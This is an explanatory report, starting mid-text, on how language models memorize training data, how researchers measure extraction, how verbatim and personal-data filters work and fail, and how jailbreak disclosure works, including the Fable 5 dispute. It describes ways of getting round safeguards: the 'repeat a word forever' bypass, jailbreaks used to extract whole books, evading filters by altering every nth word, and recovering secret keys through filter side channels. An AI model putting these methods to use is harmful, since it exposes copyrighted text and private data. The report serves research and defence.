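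The formula doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, and Hayes and colleagues leave that decision to developers. A stock phrase that appears once in 14 tries harms nobody, but a phone number that appears once in 2,302 tries might harm someone, because a user can check each answer elsewhere and discard the wrong ones. They suggest that a company could limit how many requests a user may send, so that the user can't make the necessary number of tries.

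### Copies with small changes

The standard test also counts a passage as not reproduced if the model changes a single comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. One of Meta's early Llama models had a 14.31% chance of reproducing a passage exactly. It had a 14.77% chance of producing one slightly altered version and a 6.71% chance of producing another, so its chance of producing one of the three versions was 35.79%.

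Adding up the probabilities of every possible variation is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from the original by at most two tokens. The team's method considers only the most probable continuations, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability and takes about as much computation as generating 20 answers. Random sampling can require about 100,000 answers to estimate a small probability reliably.

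Using this method on Wikipedia passages, the team found that OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, could reproduce 2.57% of them at least approximately and 1.42% exactly. For some passages in the study, the probability rose from zero to more than 85%.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduced near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in a model's output in long, almost unchanged stretches. The paper's software finds runs of identical words in the book and the output, joins runs separated by very small gaps, and discards the short ones. It then repeats the joining and discarding with slightly larger gaps allowed, keeping only stretches with at least 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words in those stretches divided by the number of words in the book.

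This is a cautious measure. It doesn't count the words in the gaps, and it counts each part of the book only once, even if the model repeats it. It can also miss text that the model copied in the wrong order. But even a low score can mean a lot of copied text. For an 80,000-word book, a score of 4% means 3,200 words.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

A capable chatbot will repeat almost any sentence when asked, even one nobody has written before, so an auditor who tests only famous quotations could mistake this ability for memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had not seen. The model repeated both groups at the same rate, so its success with the training passages was not evidence of memorization.

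Less obvious versions of this mistake occur in research. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a particular sentence, and treats finding one as evidence that the model memorized the sentence. The team confirmed that this worked for a well-known line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

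The paper proposes a matched control, in which researchers run the same test on training text and on similar text the model can't have seen, and claim memorization only where the training text scores higher. For OLMo 2 32B, the team used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated before the end of the model's training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024.

When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of unseen passages. The model could therefore have predicted about 24% of the apparent extractions without memorizing them. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% was too high, because it came from a single match that turned out to be text the model had seen.

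The same comparison can use probabilities instead of exact matches. If a researcher has 5,000 unseen passages and accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability exceeds the fifth-highest among the unseen passages. At this false alarm rate, the team estimated that the model had detectably memorized 2.64% of the training passages when tested with 50-token continuations, but only 1.06% with 10-token continuations, which produced far more matches but weaker evidence of memorization.

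A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorized, because a different test might reveal it. The method also depends on how similar the two groups of text are. Newer Wikipedia articles may be harder to predict because they cover events missing from the model's training data, which would make memorization look more common than it is. Some authors' work has no close match. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a researcher would have to use other mysteries for comparison and make a weaker claim.

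### Memorized text that nobody could extract

The team also tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on four books, comparing each with a later book by the same author. They first removed quotations of older works from the later books, because the model could have memorized those. For instance, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The threshold for each pair was the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining passage in the later book.

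By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. These estimates are less certain than the Wikipedia ones because each threshold depends on a single comparison book, so the threshold's false alarm rate is unknown.

Much of this text would never appear in practice. The model might produce even a passage just above the highest threshold only once in 10^21 tries. A 95% chance of seeing it would require about 3 × 10^21 tries, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

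The paper therefore proposes a stricter definition of extractable memorization. A passage counts only if it passes the matched comparison and a user would almost certainly get it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable as exact copies, and at least 18.7% was extractable when small differences were allowed. Reporting only the 68.5% would greatly overstate what a user could obtain, although the 12.3% alone would understate what the weights contain.

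### Disputed results for whole books

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the method behind this figure is invalid, but accepts that further training can bring out text a model memorized earlier.

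One problem is that the paper counted any run of five consecutive words that appeared in both the output and the book as a match, whereas the usual minimum is about 37 words. Five words can easily match by chance, especially because the researchers generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained and pooled all the matches. For 24 of the 243 combinations of a book and a model, the paper reported that the model had memorized 20% to 51% of the book, although its separate search for longer copied stretches found none of more than 20 words.

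The prompts may also have supplied some of the matching words, because they described the passage the model was supposed to write. In Cooper's invented example, the prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip to the marsh. A good model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the sentence. The paper removed exact five-word overlaps with the prompt, but that wouldn't catch words the model had rearranged.

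A matched control, such as running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, could have shown how much these problems affected the results. The paper's control was instead a version of GPT-4o given further training on artificial stories. By the paper's own measure, this model reproduced 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper described as almost no extraction. Cooper points out that the paper can't treat 19.4% as almost nothing in the control if the same figure means nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

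Cooper accepts that the longest copied stretches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine, so the critique doesn't show that the models had memorized little. The true share of each book could be much lower than 85–90%, but the published data aren't enough to tell how much lower. Cooper has a professional stake in the dispute, having co-written many of the studies that the critique presents as examples of good practice. Nasr and colleagues' comparison with later news articles separately supports the point about short matches, although Cooper co-wrote that study too.

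Cooper adds that evidence of memorization or extraction doesn't by itself show market substitution, which in copyright law means someone could use the output instead of buying the original. Scattered fragments are a poor substitute for a book, particularly if a reader needs the book to put them in order. Cooper estimates that the tests on GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each of the 81 books.

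### From ChatGPT in 2023 to whole novels

In early work on extracting training data, researchers had to search the web by hand to check whether GPT-2's output was copied, and they confirmed only 600 examples. Nasr and colleagues automated the check by generating a billion tokens with each of nine open models and comparing the output with the models' public training data. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of each model's output consisted of exact copies at least 50 tokens long. Each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different copied sequences.

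The team distinguished prompting a model without using its training data from the standard test, in which the tester prompts the model with part of a training text. They compared the two methods on the same set of passages for one GPT-Neo model. Only about a third of the passages that the standard test identified also appeared when the team did not use training data. The standard test therefore finds more memorized text, but it can exaggerate how much an outsider would get.

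ChatGPT at first appeared much less likely to repeat its training data than a related OpenAI model that hadn't been trained as a chatbot. In 2023 the team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and found that an ordinary extraction method produced output that was only 0.02% copied text, compared with at least 0.85% for the related model. But the team then found a bypass that made GPT-3.5 Turbo output training text about 150 times as often, and used it to recover more than 10,000 different passages for $200.

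"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" (2023) reports that ChatGPT output passages copied from its training data when asked to repeat a single word forever. The longest passage had more than 4,000 characters. Others included complete poems, computer code and personal information about dozens of people. OpenAI's training data is secret, so the team searched for matches in nine terabytes of public web text, and their count omits anything copied from elsewhere. Training the model to behave as a chatbot had made memorized text less likely to appear, but the text was still in the weights. The bypass didn't work on the other commercial models the team tried.

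*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most of the models hadn't memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

### Four commercial models and thirteen books

Those open models had no filtering layer, and the researchers could control exactly how the models generated text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could also extract books from four commercial models. They used thirteen books, eleven under US copyright and two in the public domain. Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized most of them. The table gives the best result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

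| Model | Bypass needed? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest copied stretch | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly when the researchers asked for the book's text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a bypass, and GPT-4.1 usually took many more attempts than Claude.

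This novel was an extreme case, since most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: this one, *1984*, and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. All the models failed the opening test for one of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*. The team had chosen mostly books that another model had memorized, so the results don't show how much of a typical book these models could reproduce.

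As a control, the researchers tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. This makes it very unlikely that the models were inventing matching text or copying it from the prompt, which contained only a short piece from the beginning of each book. A chance match thousands of words long is also practically impossible.

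Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these percentages to rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model and usually reported the single run that recovered the most text. They did not try the bypass on Gemini or Grok, where it might have changed the result. The figures show that extraction was possible under particular conditions, but not that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorized more than the others or that GPT-4.1 was generally safer.

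Such a ranking would be misleading. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 4.0% partly because it stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue. The researchers recovered more of the books with a more intensive method that relied on more of the original text, so the 4.0% is only a lower limit on what the model had memorized.

Near-verbatim recall also misses looser forms of copying. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output used the book's characters and followed parts of its plot. The researchers noticed similar material from all four models but didn't measure it. Copyright law can cover more than word-for-word copying, so an output that scores zero may still infringe.

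All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer ones, so the results aren't evidence about Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Larger models memorized more in the GPT-Neo experiments, but those models were all trained on the same data. Outsiders can't tell from size alone whether the newer systems memorize more, because they don't know how often a particular book occurs in a commercial model's training data or how thoroughly the company removed duplicates.

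## Output filters against verbatim text and personal data

Retraining a large model without the passages it has memorized is usually too expensive, so companies try to catch copied text in the model's output. Verbatim filters compare the output with stored text, while personal-data detectors usually look for anything that resembles a name, an address or a phone number.

### How a verbatim filter works

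The company first chooses what to protect, such as a set of books, all public code or the model's entire training data. Software cuts this text into short overlapping pieces. Suppose the pieces are five words long and the collection contains this invented sentence:

*The lighthouse keeper counted seven gulls before the storm reached the harbour wall.*

The first piece is "the lighthouse keeper counted seven", the second is "lighthouse keeper counted seven gulls", and so on, for nine pieces in all. The pieces overlap because a copy can begin at any word. The software stores them in an index so it can look up a piece without searching the whole collection.

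Each time the model adds a word, the filter looks up the last five words. If it finds a match, it can withhold the answer, cut it off or make the model choose a different word. Some filters act on a single five-word match, while others act only when the match reaches a set length.

The table shows how a filter that blocks any matching piece would treat four outputs, using pieces of five words and then of three.

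| Output | Five-word pieces | Three-word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The protected sentence, word for word | Blocked | Blocked |
| "The lighthouse keeper counted six gulls before the storm hit the harbour wall." | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Most shops closed before the storm." | Allowed | Blocked |
| A book review that quotes the protected sentence | Blocked | Blocked |

The second output keeps 11 of the 13 words, but no five consecutive words match, so a filter that checks five-word sequences misses it. Checking shorter sequences catches it but also blocks an ordinary remark about shops. Both settings block the review, because text matching doesn't distinguish a fair quotation from an unwanted copy.

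A filter that replaces words could produce the altered sentence by itself. After "The lighthouse keeper counted", "seven" would complete a stored piece, so the filter blocks it and the model writes "six". The model can then continue with the memorized sentence until "reached" would complete another piece. If each piece is n words long, changing every nth word is enough to avoid a match, so a copy can keep (n−1)/n of the original, or 80% for five-word pieces and 90% for ten-word pieces.

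### Exact copies and near-copies

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested a word-replacing filter called MemFree on the GPT-Neo models. The filter stored only ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data.

MemFree keeps its index in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records each piece as a few marks in a long row of bits. If any of a piece's marks is missing, the piece is definitely not in the collection. If all are present, it probably is, but other pieces may have left the same marks. For a false alarm rate f, the number of bits needed per piece is:

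−ln(f) / (ln 2)²

At a false positive rate of 1%, the index needs about 9.6 bits for each piece of text, however long the piece is. The index for some 800 gigabytes of training text left out the rarer pieces and took up 1.6 gigabytes. Including them would have brought it to 40.5 gigabytes. Ten thousand lookups took about 0.05 seconds.

The researchers gave the largest GPT-Neo model the beginnings of 30,000 passages from its training data. Without the filter, it completed more than 12,000 of them exactly. With the filter, it completed four, all of which had occurred too rarely to be in the index.

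But some of the filtered answers were still close copies, many of them lists of numbers. In a separate measurement without the filter, counting near-copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the number of memorized passages. In the worst case, a filter that stopped every exact copy would have missed half of the copied passages. The team chose the cutoff for near-copies by reading examples, and warned that this cutoff could count too many passages or too few.

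The team also tested the filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The filter stopped an exact copy of a famous piece of code, but Copilot produced recognizable copies when the request called for a different style. Even without such a request, Copilot sometimes made small errors in memorized code that were enough to avoid a match. These were individual cases from 2022, so they don't show how often the filter failed.

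MemFree could also interfere with legitimate text. The team checked how many ten-token pieces of the correct answers in standard tests would trigger it. For summaries of scientific papers, only 1.38% of the pieces did, but 86.8% of the summaries contained at least one that did. Most of these hits were probably false alarms from the Bloom filter. At a 1% false alarm rate, a text with 200 pieces has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. These do little harm when the filter changes a single word, but they would make a filter that blocks whole answers useless.

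Other hits were real matches with common text. Summaries of US bills triggered the filter on 3.0% of their pieces, partly because they contained the long official names of laws. In one Russian test, the rate was 42.9%. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was built for English, so ten tokens covered only a few Russian words. A company that filters several languages therefore needs to set a separate match length for each.

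Near-copies remain a problem. *SCOPE* (2025) compared MemFree with its own method for reducing copying and noted that paraphrases and minor edits could get past MemFree. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues extracted long book passages from commercial models that had safeguards, though outsiders can't tell which of these models used a verbatim filter.

### The filters at GitHub and Google

GitHub introduced Copilot's filter in June 2022. For customers who turned it on, the filter blocked suggestions with 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. According to GitHub's *Preview* (November 2022), blocking was useful in some contexts but not all. A programmer may be glad to reuse a well-known function if the licence allows it, but needs to know where the code came from.

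According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub's site. Customers can now have Copilot discard matching suggestions, or allow them and receive links to the matching files along with any licence it finds. GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

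GitHub's index doesn't include private repositories or code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it also lacks the newest code. When a customer allows matches, Copilot provides references only for suggestions the programmer accepts, and it doesn't check suggestions the programmer has changed.

A match doesn't prove that the model copied anything. GitHub recommends testing the feature by asking for commonly used code, such as FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that many programmers have solved in nearly the same way.

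Gemini models have a recitation check. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says that when an answer stops with the reason "RECITATION", the output may resemble "certain data". The guide doesn't identify the data or give a minimum match length, so outsiders can't calculate what the check should catch.

Like GitHub, Google sometimes cites a source instead of blocking the text. According to Google's documentation, its cloud products cite web pages and code that they quote at length. Programmers who use Gemini Code Assist can also choose to block suggestions that match cited sources. A citation can include where the passage starts and ends, and the source's title, publication date and licence.

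Users have reported false alarms from the recitation check. On Google's developer forum, Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, described running about 24,000 documents through a Gemini 1.5 model before many answers suddenly began to stop. The documents were freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. In another thread, *Encountering the finishReason*, a user reported the same problem with documents they had permission to copy. These reports can't establish a false alarm rate, because people rarely post about answers that arrive normally. But they fit the way a matching filter works, since it compares only the words of a text, which aren't enough to determine who has permission to use it.

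### How much ordinary answers overlap with the web

Most users aren't trying to extract training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much existing text appears in answers to ordinary requests. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, such as writing essays, stories and tutorials. They searched ten terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 characters, excluding text already in the prompt.

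On average, 7% to 15% of each model's output consisted of such strings. Gemini models had the lowest rates and Claude 3 Opus the highest. Two large collections of real conversations with older models gave similar results. The web text ended in March 2022 and excluded private sources, so the models may have reproduced more of their training data than the search found.

A 50-character match is weak evidence of copying because many of the matched strings were stock phrases, though some appeared on only a handful of web pages. The researchers therefore compared the models' output with human writing on the same subjects. More than half of the human texts contained no match, while the models' median share of matching text was as high as 7.5%.

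Movie reviews by human writers seemed to be an exception, with an average overlap of more than 7%, because a few plagiarists had raised the average. The team examined 135 human reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text and found that 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

The models' overlap also depended on the task. It was at least three times as high in explanatory writing as in creative writing, and it averaged more than 27% in encyclopedia articles. It was almost twice as high in news articles about events before a model's training ended as in articles about later events. Common news phrasing can't explain that difference, so memorization probably contributed.

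Only about 2.5% of the answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. A filter with GitHub's threshold of 150 characters would not affect most ordinary answers, but one that blocked every 50-character match would interrupt a large share of them. At the measured rate, 10 million answers would still include about 1,000 with a copied passage of at least 1,000 characters. The models date from 2024, so the rate may be different today.

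Aerni and colleagues also tested whether instructions could replace a filter. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap from around 16% to around 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for GPT and Claude models, but some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. During the study, some Gemini answers stopped with a recitation error and some OpenAI answers broke off mid-sentence, but these safeguards didn't catch every copy.

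### Detecting personal data

A filter like GitHub's wouldn't catch a phone number on its own, because the number is much shorter than 150 characters. Personal-data detectors look for patterns. An email address has a recognisable form, and a payment card number ends in a check digit that software can recalculate, which rules out about nine in ten random numbers. Names and street addresses are less regular, so detectors often use a classifier trained on labelled text to find words that are likely to refer to a person or a place. The software can then mask the item or block the answer.

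These methods can recognise a phone number, but not whether it is private. A public library's number has the same form as the home number of someone who works there. Whether a number is private depends on whose it is and how it became available, and often neither is clear from the text.

The model may also have invented the number, or the user may have pasted it into the conversation and asked for a contact list. Checking each item against the training data would help with some of these cases, but it wouldn't show whether a home address is on the web because its owner published it or because somebody leaked it. Ippolito and colleagues likewise describe the line between memorized personal information and knowledge of common facts as blurred.

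Guard models with a privacy category have the same difficulty. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, privacy accounted for 33.9% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels on web sentences that the pretraining filters had passed, but the labels don't separate sentences with leaked information from those with ordinary facts about people.

A company can reduce the harm from such errors by setting different rules for different kinds of data. It could mask every card number, since few answers need one, but an assistant that masked every name couldn't answer many questions about history.

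### What a filter can reveal

A verbatim filter can itself leak information about the training data. If it blocks every passage in that data, a block is evidence that the model trained on the passage, and a passage that gets through wasn't in the data. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) examined how Copilot's filter treated code of different ages and inferred that the collection of its training data had ended around October 2021. That matched the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time.

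This revealed little of value because the code was already public. In a second experiment, the team simulated a GPT-Neo filter containing 1,000 secret cryptographic keys. The models had never trained on the keys, but the researchers recovered about 90% of them from the filter's behaviour. The success rate was almost the same for three models of very different sizes, as expected if the leak came from the filter rather than the model.

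The experiment doesn't show that such an attack would work on a commercial service. The attack required knowing how each secret text began, and it took an average of about 340,000 requests per key. A company that limited requests or watched for unusual activity might stop it early. A company can also avoid most of this risk by filling its filter with published books or public code instead of private records.

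GitHub's current design may also reveal less about what the model was trained on. Copilot now checks an index of public repositories that GitHub updates every few months, so a match shows only that the code is in the index, not that the model trained on it.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a related leak in filters that compare requests from different users to detect attacks. In a test with an image classifier, such a filter revealed exactly which of 2,000 images other users had submitted. Comparing requests across users makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by using several accounts, but it can expose what other people have asked.

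### Guiding the model away from copied text

Some newer methods reduce copying without storing the protected text. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine the model with a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method calculates the probability of every possible next token from both models:

p(token) ∝ s(token)^w × r(token)^(1−w)

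Here, s is the safe model's probability, r is the main model's, and w is the weight given to the safe model. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the main model gives the memorized word a probability of 99% while the safe model gives it 1%. With equal weights, the combined probability is 50%. If this happened for ten words in a row, the chance of reproducing all ten would fall from about 90% to about 0.1%.

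The method sets w automatically. It limits how far the combined predictions may depart from the safe model's over the whole answer, and any allowance unused at one step carries over to later ones. The allowance starts smaller if the prompt itself looks like memorized text. The main model can therefore contribute more where the two models agree and less where it seems to be reproducing memorized text.

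In tests by He and colleagues, which used six pairs of models and passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the main model and the safe one. The text stayed nearly as fluent and factually accurate as the main model's. With Llama 3.1 70B, generating text took about 1.1 times as long.

Because the method acts on probabilities, it can reduce near-copies as well as exact ones. Its mathematical guarantee limits only the distance from the safe model, so it doesn't prevent copying of text the safe model has memorized. Openly licensed text can also contain personal information. The method needs the main model's probabilities, which commercial providers rarely reveal.

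### Removing duplicates before training

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages from the training data, reduces how much text a model memorizes. It can protect text that nobody thought to put in a filter, including private details that a website repeated on hundreds of pages. Unlike a filter, it also keeps working after a company publishes the model's weights.

Deduplication doesn't eliminate memorization. Like a filter, it can miss near copies, because software that removes only exact duplicates will keep a reprint with small changes. If someone complains about a finished model, the company can add the text to its filter within days, while deduplication would require training a new model.

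Deduplication can also leak private information. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that someone who can plant material in the training data could sometimes learn whether a particular item was there by checking whether deduplication had removed the planted near-copies. This happened even with differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one example can influence the model. In one case the theoretical limit on privacy loss was 1, but the measured loss for deduplication and training together was at least 7.5. The researchers still recommend deduplication because leaving duplicates in the data is much riskier.

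A stricter option is to leave copyrighted works out of the training data. *EngGPT2* (2026) excluded websites of publishers, news outlets and ebook collections, and removed pages with copyright notices or other signs of professional editing. This also protects against paraphrases that a verbatim filter would miss, but copies on sites missing from the exclusion list can still end up in the training data. He et al. warn that excluding copyrighted material altogether can make a model considerably worse, because it is usually of higher quality than other text.

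## Disclosure, repair and legal consequences after a failure is found

The usual practice for flaws in ordinary software is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and keeps the details secret for a fixed period, often 90 days, while the maker repairs the flaw. Then the finder publishes them. The secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to act. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can warn them all. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, which has done this since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

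This practice suits filters less well than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, then confirm that the old attack fails. To stop a bypass, a company may have to retrain a classifier on examples of it. The new classifier may catch the reported version but miss a variation, and it may block more harmless requests.

### From report to repair

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the product and found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. An attack that exploited them worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

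Between May and August 2025, the AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on flaws in its biological safeguards, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by retraining classifiers and to others by changing its product software or policy enforcement. Some of the flaws arose because the product let certain material in or out unchecked, not because a classifier was inaccurate.

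The institute retested the system after each round of repairs and, according to OpenAI, concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI also says that by the end, developing a universal attack triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing.

The institute couldn't do the same for the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which OpenAI had updated after the institute reported a jailbreak. FAR.AI's later tests used fixed attacks based on public techniques, so they don't show whether the repair worked. A convincing retest would repeat the reported bypass, try variations on it and measure whether the repair had increased false alarms.

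### What happened after 90 days

Ahmed and colleagues followed the standard 90-day disclosure procedure after discovering in August 2025 that their method could extract books from four commercial models. On September 9 they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems, though they don't specify which in their paper.

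By late November, Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app, though the paper doesn't attribute this to the report. Withdrawing a model removes the risk for users of that app but doesn't fix the underlying failure.

The team then published its method and results, but the only full-length outputs it released were of two books in the public domain. Publishing was easier to justify here than it would be for a weapons jailbreak, because the main danger was unauthorised copying of books that anyone can buy. A fixed disclosure deadline is riskier when the unrepaired flaw could help someone build a weapon.

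### Complaints from people who report jailbreaks

Many testers don't even get an acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Users can complain about a particular answer with these buttons, but can't explain a method that produces many such answers.

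The existing bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks also impose secrecy. Testers must be accepted into a program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks outside the program without the company's consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. It is unclear whether a tester may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Testers outside the programs face legal uncertainty because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and promises not to take legal action against security researchers often don't clearly cover jailbreaks.

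Secrecy does have a purpose, because harmful answers remain dangerous after a repair and a published prompt may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. But they would let testers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a deadline, and inform governments and other affected companies.

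Their other main complaint is that companies themselves grade the reports, often by unpublished rules. A company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to rate a successful one as minor. It may also worry that a written record of a known danger would help someone sue it. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has good contacts at them, but it still reports that companies dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for repairs.

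The proposed remedy is an independent clearing house that would grade reports, warn every affected company and publish how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool depends on companies choosing to respond.

Anthropic already has a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened it after a reported bypass led the US government to restrict the model.

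### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and posted screenshots of answers about subjects including cybersecurity and explosives.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied its safety systems had been jailbroken. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also distinguished between overcoming the model's own refusals and defeating the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. That distinction is reasonable for judging severity, but refusal training is also a safeguard, so an answer it should have prevented would still be a bypass in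 the ordinary sense.

In a second claim, Amazon researchers reported a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of the report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on the afternoon of June 12. The directive used export control law to require a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

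Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company complied but objected to recalling a widely used product over what it considered a narrow finding. The company argued that no one could release a leading model if the government applied that standard to every company.

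On June 26 the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters and reported by DW. The department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

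Fable 5 returned with a new classifier for the reported method. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and that very rarely the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known method, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

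### What remains in dispute

The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about how much the bypass exposed. Administration officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

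If those results are right, an attacker would have gained very little from the report itself. But they don't fully resolve the government's concern. Weaker models can find easy vulnerabilities, so the fact that they matched Fable 5 on these doesn't show what the same method would have achieved on harder ones. Finding out would require testing the method on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 could find.

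Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. SC Media reports that signatories of an open letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also argued that the bypass had enabled only defensive work. Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, also called for the controls to end, saying defenders needed the models. Many of these experts use such models in their work, so they have relevant knowledge but also an interest in keeping access.

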